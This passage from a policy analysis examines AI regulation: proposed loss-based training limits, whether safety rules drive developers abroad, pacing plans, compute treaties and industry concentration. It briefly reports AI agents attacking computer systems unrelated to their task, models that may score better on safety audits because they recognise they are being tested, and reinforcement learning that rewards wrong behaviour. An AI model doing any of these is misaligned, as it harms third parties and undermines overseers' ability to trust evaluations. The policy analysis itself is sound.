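Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November scores 0.732. At the rate of improvement METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so the first limit would have to be in place very soon.

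Developers would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and a limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

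### Why a perplexity limit could push labs towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan, who replied on 4 December, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. One reason is the problem already seen with GPT-4o and o3, that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
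|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. Customers pay for useful work, and hardly any of them care about a model's loss before reinforcement learning, so a developer can let that loss get worse at almost no commercial cost. To look weaker on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This resembles the French headcount problem, except that a developer could change its loss without reporting anything false.

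The objection with the most serious safety implications is that labs would pretrain smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model is scored. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intense training can make that behaviour worse. Kaplan supports this with audit results for four recent Claude models that went through post-training together. The smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour, 3.19, and the largest had the best, 2.67.

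Four models from one company are not much evidence, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made its score look better than it should. OpenAI also worries, reasonably, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

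Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of closed models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress (the 95% range for the share remaining is 35–75%).

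The real share could be larger. During those 18 months, developers were free to improve pretraining and divided their effort accordingly. Under a limit, they would move people and chips to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan predicts, and progress there might speed up. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies under such a limit. He also notes that high perplexity does not guarantee a weak model, because a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

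Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to stay under all of these by shifting effort from one kind of training to another. But labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders could not check the figures by testing public products. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to what staff have.

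## Whether safety rules drive developers and products elsewhere

A developer that dislikes a safety rule can also threaten to leave, and opponents of regulation often predict that it will. In the strongest version of their argument, one country makes developers test their models for months before release, and no other country does. Engineers and investors move away, or the companies stay and fall behind. Someone abroad builds an equally dangerous model a little later, probably with less care, and criminals can use it across borders. The country that regulated alone then faces the same risk as before, but has less influence over the technology and weaker models for its own defence.

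American politicians who argue that safety rules drive developers elsewhere usually have China in mind. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The argument that safety rules drive developers and products elsewhere combines three claims: that labs move, that companies withhold products, and that foreign rivals catch up. These claims need different evidence because a company can keep a product out of Europe without moving any engineers, and a rival can catch up even if no lab moves.

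### Where the labs went

In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that California's SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving away. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the prediction was never tested.

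California's SB 53, a transparency law milder than SB 1047, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is some evidence that requiring labs to publish a safety framework does not drive them away, but it is little evidence about the effects of the audits and legal liability in SB 1047. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California over state officials' scrutiny of the company's restructuring, but OpenAI stayed.

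Much of the training takes place outside California, but developers had begun building in other states before SB 53 existed. OpenAI has used a huge site in Abilene, Texas, Amazon built one for Anthropic in Indiana, and xAI has one in Memphis, Tennessee. These places offered land and electricity quickly. xAI was setting up in Memphis the same summer that its owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047. Abiri shows that a shortage of energy was the reason Anthropic warned the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas.

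Predictions that AI companies would leave Europe have also held up poorly so far. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and the company has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich. In June 2023 more than 150 European executives, including some from Siemens and Renault, warned that the act could push innovative companies abroad. France's Mistral, which lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, stayed in Paris, raised €1.7 billion in 2025 and announced a data centre nearby.

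Still, opening an office to sell subscriptions is different from opening a research lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both put researchers in Zurich, which is outside the EU, but the city's technical university and Google's large office there probably explain this better than the AI Act does. Europe also had few frontier developers before the act, so there were hardly any to drive out. The act could have discouraged founders from starting companies in Europe, but that effect would not show up in a list of existing labs.

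### Products that Europeans got late or not at all

The evidence that companies withhold products is much stronger.

| Product | Law at issue | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, an assistant | Data protection (GDPR) | United States, September 2023 | March 2025, with text chat only |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Data protection (GDPR) | September 2024 | No licence for developers based in the EU |
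| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Competition (Digital Markets Act) | October 2024 | March 2025 |

These cases show how companies respond to European regulation in general, but they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. None of the laws involved is an AI safety law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all three decisions.

Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts. The version it released nine months later was not trained on Europeans' posts. Meta began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it. A privacy campaigner could fairly call the delay a success, since the law was meant to make Meta settle whether it could use the data before doing so.

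The Llama case did more to displace development. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It planned to release them in Britain, whose data protection law is nearly identical, so it seems to have objected to how European authorities might apply the law. The licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which this time covered the whole family because every model was multimodal.

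Llama 4's licence let Europeans use products that contained the model, but a start-up in Berlin could not lawfully build on it. A start-up in Boston could build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to customers in Berlin. European developers lost more than European consumers, although the developers could still use open-weight models from Mistral or Alibaba.

Apple said in June 2024 that the Digital Markets Act's demands for compatibility with rivals' products could compromise its users' privacy and security. In October 2024 it released its AI features on European Macs but held them back on iPhones. The act's strictest duties covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's, so the difference links the delay to the act and gives Apple's explanation some support, though Apple may also have hoped that disappointed customers would complain to Brussels. Few customers lost much, because the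 features worked only in English until the end of March 2025, when Apple added German, French, Italian and Spanish and opened the features to European iPhones in the same update.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to study how losing the tool affected programmers. They followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France and compared the change in the Italians' activity with the change in the other two countries, where ChatGPT remained available.

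The study's headline result was that output fell by about 50% over the first two working days. The study measured output by whether a user published a software release that day, which is rare. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of coding showed no significant change, and neither did users without a listed organisation. The effect was no longer detectable over the next three working days.

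Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper, which had reported a halving of output, with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a larger study of over 36,000 users. They added Spain to the comparison and used wider measures of output over four working days. The ban had no significant overall effect on output in the new study, though Italians became about a third less likely to close a reported software problem on a given day. Less experienced users became roughly 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix.

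Another study of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. Because the results range from a small loss to a gain for beginners, the ban is a poor basis for estimating how much a restriction reduces productivity.

The evidence on circumvention is more consistent. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. They fell back over the next three days, probably because people had found what they needed. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. These figures don't measure how many people got back into ChatGPT. Circumvention also makes the measured effect of a ban smaller than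 its effect on the people who lost access. If a quarter of the affected users had kept their access, a measured fall of 8.7% would imply a fall of 11.6% among those who lost it.

Users got around the rule within days. OpenAI complied within a month, restoring the service in Italy on 28 April after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

### Whether rivals catch up

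Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the willingness to give up safety oversight in exchange for speed. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers substantially, and the lead adds more to security than the loss of oversight takes away.

Abiri argues against a lasting American lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. However, the time by which Chinese models trail American ones has barely changed. American developers seem to need to keep advancing to stay ahead, and a rule that slowed them down could reduce their lead.

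How much of its lead a country would lose by adopting a safety rule depends on the kind of rule. If a company tests each model for a month before release and works on the next one meanwhile, its releases come a month late and the delay does not grow. A rule that slows research itself creates a delay that keeps growing. If American developers slowed down by a fifth and Chinese developers kept their old pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in 35 months. If Chinese developers copied so much from American models through distillation that half of the slowdown passed on to them, the lead would last 70 months. Distillation therefore makes it safer for the leader to slow down.

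On the cost of regulation, Abiri relies on the Porter hypothesis and on the claim that car exhaust rules "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla did earn a lot by selling regulatory credits to other carmakers, but BYD also had years of Chinese subsidies. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets fits AI badly, since far more private money goes to the United States, which has no general federal AI safety law, than to Europe or China. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a duty to publish a safety framework costs a frontier lab very little compared with its spending on chips. Nobody has shown that such a duty measurably slowed a lab down.

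The reply is strongest on security, because some of the danger comes from a country's own labs, whatever its rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. An American rule could make such an accident less likely even if China changed nothing. It could also reduce misuse of the strongest models during the months when only American companies have them. But it could do little about a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download half a year later. The United States therefore gains some safety by regulating alone, though less than it would from a shared rule.

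China also regulates AI. Abiri notes that its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, which the government apparently thought too burdensome, but kept security assessments and content rules. If two rival governments each loosen their rules because they expect the other to, both can end up with less oversight than they would have chosen alone.

### Pacing among companies

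Shared rules would remove much of the incentive to leave, because a developer would gain little by moving to a country with the same rules. In September 2026, Amodei proposed introducing such rules in stages. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier lab, developers in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this proposal into an outline for legislation that included risk assessments, outside testing, the embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors.

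Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. If that is right, it is a small example of the displacement argument, since a company acting alone chose less than a quarter of the delay it wants for everyone. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

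Development would continue during the waiting period, with researchers using older models to help them. The loss would be the difference between the old model's help and the new one's, which could become large if AI takes over more of the research. If a lab that finished two models a year instead did nothing during each wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose four to six months a year and use up a seven-month lead in 14 to 21 months.

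The harder problem for the plan is that it needs more time than the American lead allows, unless export controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead is less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. But Amodei wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances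 of China joining at "very low" but thought it worth trying.

Amodei's plan may make Chinese cooperation less likely, because it asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The telecoms expert Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. A supporter of the plan could answer that China has more reason to negotiate if it can't expect to win the race. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

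### The Manchester Compact and treaties with compute limits

In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

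The proposal so far contains no compute limit or penalty, and G20 members may resist anything stricter. On 2 September 2026 the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. All members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Independent checks might be compatible with this approach if existing agencies carried them out.

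In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed a treaty creating a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit.

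In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight treaty proposals. They think members could track new chips because so few companies make the chips or the memory and machines they require. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A treaty would therefore need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands almost as much as the countries that train models. Taiwan is not in the G20, and the Netherlands is a member only through the EU.

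Chips that already exist are harder to control. Of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has matched only 15% to specific data centres, though it can name the owners of many more. Satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at full speed, such a site could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. A site with 1,000 chips could do it in twelve days and would be far too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as developers need less compute for a dangerous model.

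| Shared rule | Who would have to join | What outsiders could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting period in US law | Every American frontier lab | Chinese labs could use new models in research at once |
| The Manchester Compact | The United States, China and the other G20 members | A lab could move to a country outside the group, unless members applied the standards to models sold at home |
| A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP | The United States, China and the main chipmaking countries | A country could train on chips it already had, rent more abroad or build its own |

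Small countries would have the least capacity to develop AI outside a treaty, because they would soon need new chips from companies in member countries. China would have the most, since it already owns the equivalent of at least a million H100s and Huawei would keep making chips. China's existing chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day if they were all used for one training run. Other non-members could rent computing power, because only one of the eight proposals would restrict their access to cloud computing. Chinese developers relied on renting while the US chip controls allowed it.

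## Whether restrictions concentrate the AI industry

A small developer that can't move abroad or afford to comply may stop training its own models, leaving that work to larger companies. Critics of licensing expect this, and some think the large companies want it. But the AI industry was already concentrated when most of the rules arrived. At the end of 2025, just before California's frontier law took effect, five US companies owned most of the world's leading AI chips.

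### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Licensing does this very well because a company without a licence can't sell.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had used the phrase "regulatory capture" again about Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development.

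The argument can hold even if everyone who warns about the dangers is sincere. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was harmful and wanted it banned, while bootleggers profited from the ban. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source competition.

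Critics of restrictions who support open source, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that control of AI by a few companies would itself be dangerous. Licensing is also especially difficult for people who publish model weights. A university group has no sales revenue to pay for testing, and it could not withdraw a published model even if its licence required it to.

Large companies have sometimes asked for such rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, though he wanted to spare smaller companies. Senator Adam Schiff, who has since introduced a licensing bill, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation." A critic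 would take their support as a warning that the rules could favor large companies.

The companies' lobbying record is mixed, however. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which is hard to explain if strict safety rules mainly help large developers. Motives also matter less than Sacks suggests, because a company can profit from a rule that is worth having anyway. The rule's cost to smaller competitors matters more.

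### How fixed costs favour large companies

Suppose complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. If the smaller company keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, it has only $8 million to put toward compliance. It would need $25 million in revenue to cover compliance alone, with nothing left to pay researchers.

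Waiting for approval also hurts start-ups more than large companies. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing on sale loses about $15 million during a 90-day review, while a large company can keep selling its previous model.

Some compliance costs grow with the company. A company with more models has more to test, and one with more users has more incidents to investigate. But writing a safety framework or setting up a secure testing system costs about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million.

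### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

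Johnson and his co-authors measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest company closes and its customers all go to the largest, the index rises to 5,800. Much of the increase in concentration after the GDPR came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

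The main reason may have been liability rather than the vendors' own compliance costs. Websites can be liable for how their vendors handle visitors' data, so a cautious website might keep a famous vendor and drop an obscure one. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier might do the same. However, the changes had faded by the end of 2018 except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study also measured how many websites used each vendor, not how much they paid.

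The effect on mobile apps looks much larger. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

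Many of the apps that left had few users, so the number of departures overstates the immediate loss. The drop in new apps could matter more, since nobody knows in advance which will succeed. But the store served users worldwide, so there was no clearly unaffected group of apps to compare against, and Google tightened its own requirements for developers in the same year. The long-run estimate also depends on the model's assumptions.

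The GDPR covers even one-person app companies, and some apps cost so little to make that a few weeks of legal work can deter their developers. Frontier models cost far more to build, and most frontier laws exempt small companies. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to a licensing rule with no size threshold than to the laws in California and New York.

### Compliance costs and training costs

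Supporters of regulation reply that the cost of training already excludes nearly everyone whom a high threshold would cover. At $2 per chip-hour, with H100s running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, the final training run alone would cost roughly as much as this:

| Training compute | Cost of the final run | $10 million of compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | 720% |
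| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 72% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 7% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

The shares would be smaller if the costs included experiments and salaries. Even so, the reply is much weaker for a threshold of 10^25 than for one of 10^26, because the lower threshold would cover many more models, including some from smaller competitors. Anthropic wants the lower threshold, which Sacks has warned could raise costs.

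Published estimates of compliance costs are mostly well below $10 million. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI products, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a proposed reporting rule for the largest models and computing clusters would take all affected companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would be $1 million a year, or less than 1% of the cost of one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

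These estimates cover much less than a licensing regime would require. The European one concerns ordinary high-risk products, and the American one mainly concerns filling in reports. Neither includes the cost of delaying a launch, defending a lawsuit or protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service. Security could easily cost more than the paperwork, though a developer whose weights are worth stealing would need much of it even if no law required it.

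### Government review of American models

The federal government has begun to review new models before release, even without a licensing law. In an order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both until officials lifted the restrictions. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The administration approved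 a broad launch on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after the action against Anthropic, other companies could no longer treat the reviews as voluntary. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. That power favours companies with political influence, which are not always the largest. Anthropic was an industry leader when it lost access to its own market.

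The known delays so far have affected the biggest developers, and GPT-5.6's lasted only twelve days. This does not fit the simple view that licensing shuts out start-ups. But staged releases could still disadvantage small companies that build products on these models, if the first "trusted partners" are large software companies that compete with them. Getting a model twelve days later would hardly matter, but getting it several months later could.

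Secrecy is a more serious disadvantage for small developers. The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read it were large, and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A start-up can't prepare for a test whose standards it hasn't seen. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

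Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord with the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Since all six signatories are large companies or belong to one, the accord does not directly burden smaller developers.

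### The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Congress is considering more formal systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, small developers could gain something, since a published rule is easier to follow than a secret one.

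Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. The July version, which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored with Trahan's support, sorted developers into tiers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counted revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and included affiliated companies.

| Tier in the July bill | Who would be in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
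| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Also hire a government-licensed verifier with access to internal records at any time |

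These tiers answer much of the fixed-cost objection. If audits and related work cost $10 million a year, a company that just qualified for the large tier would pay $30 million over three years, or 3% of the tier's $1 billion minimum for AI spending. That is also 60% of the tier's $50 million minimum for revenue, but a company with so little revenue relative to its spending would already depend on investors' money. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would stay in the bottom tier even if it had spent $5 billion.

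Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the bill as targeted, saying it recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The June draft of another federal bill, the Great American AI Act, likewise applied its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reports.

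The July bill could still apply to some small companies, because it counted both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards a model's compute. A start-up that fine-tuned someone else's model of 10^26 operations might count as a frontier developer, depending on how officials interpreted "trained". It would then have to publish a report on the adapted model, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

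The July bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which would protect small companies from a gradual extension of the rules. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also fall below the bill's compute threshold.

The bill would also have limited the government's discretion. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. These rules would give a company without allies in the White House more protection than it has now.

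The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on frontier safety audits and reporting, sparing companies from following several similar laws. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills, including the revised version of Trahan's, overrides stronger state laws. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers to handle the overlapping laws than medium-sized ones can. The smallest companies are exempt from the main duties in California and New York.

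Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would have private verification organisations do much of the checking. If only a few are qualified, the biggest developers could book most of the verifiers' time and leave a newcomer waiting. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a release requirement works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If an understaffed agency delayed approvals instead of approving models without proper checks, companies with only one product would be hurt most. The SAFE AI Act, the third bill, would have the government test models itself.

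### Registration in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's filing system for public generative AI services provides several years of evidence on approval before release. The 2024 technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions in a test of at least 1,000 from the bank, and must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse. Most of this work costs the same regardless of how many users the service has.

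The first approvals, at the end of August 2023, went to a mix of large companies, start-ups and state-backed laboratories. They included Baidu and ByteDance, as well as the start-ups Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and Baichuan, which was only a few months old. These start-ups could open their services about two weeks before Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public. The regulator's published totals of approvals then grew quickly.

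| Date | Services filed since August 2023 |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 117 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |

These numbers make it unlikely that the system admits only a few favoured large companies. But they don't show that registration is easy, because the lists leave out rejected applications, companies that never applied and how long each applicant waited. The lists also count services rather than customers, so a few companies could serve almost everyone even if hundreds of small medical or legal assistants are registered.

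China also has a lighter procedure for apps that use an already approved model, and 435 apps had completed it by the end of 2025. The procedure lets a small company enter the market without the full assessment, but gives it a reason to build on an approved model instead of training its own. The system might therefore increase the number of AI products while reducing the number of companies that train models. Free open-weight models limit the power those companies would gain.

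Foreign companies are more clearly excluded. None of the leading American chatbots was on the registration lists by the end of 2025, so registration helps protect Chinese developers as a group. However, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China anyway.

### Who gets scarce chips

Chip controls can concentrate an industry even if they impose no paperwork on developers, because large buyers are better able to secure scarce chips. They can pay in advance, order before a restriction takes effect and rent whole data centres abroad. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than a hundred times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips, shortly before the US government required an export licence for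 them.

Some Chinese start-ups then stopped training their own base models, the general models that companies build products on. In early 2025, 01.AI gave up pretraining very large models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said only the biggest companies could afford it. 01.AI began selling products based on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan concentrated on medicine and built its main medical model of 2025 on Alibaba's Qwen.

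Scarce chips probably contributed, but DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave both companies another reason to stop training large models. A start-up has little to gain from spending tens of millions of dollars on a model that is worse than a free one. But other small developers, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, continued to train large models, and in January 2026 Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by listing their shares in Hong Kong.

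Three American start-ups also stopped competing to build frontier models, although no export control kept them from buying chips and they did not need a licence to release a model. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which then relied more on other companies' models. Their exit suggests that the cost of frontier training can concentrate the industry even without such restrictions.

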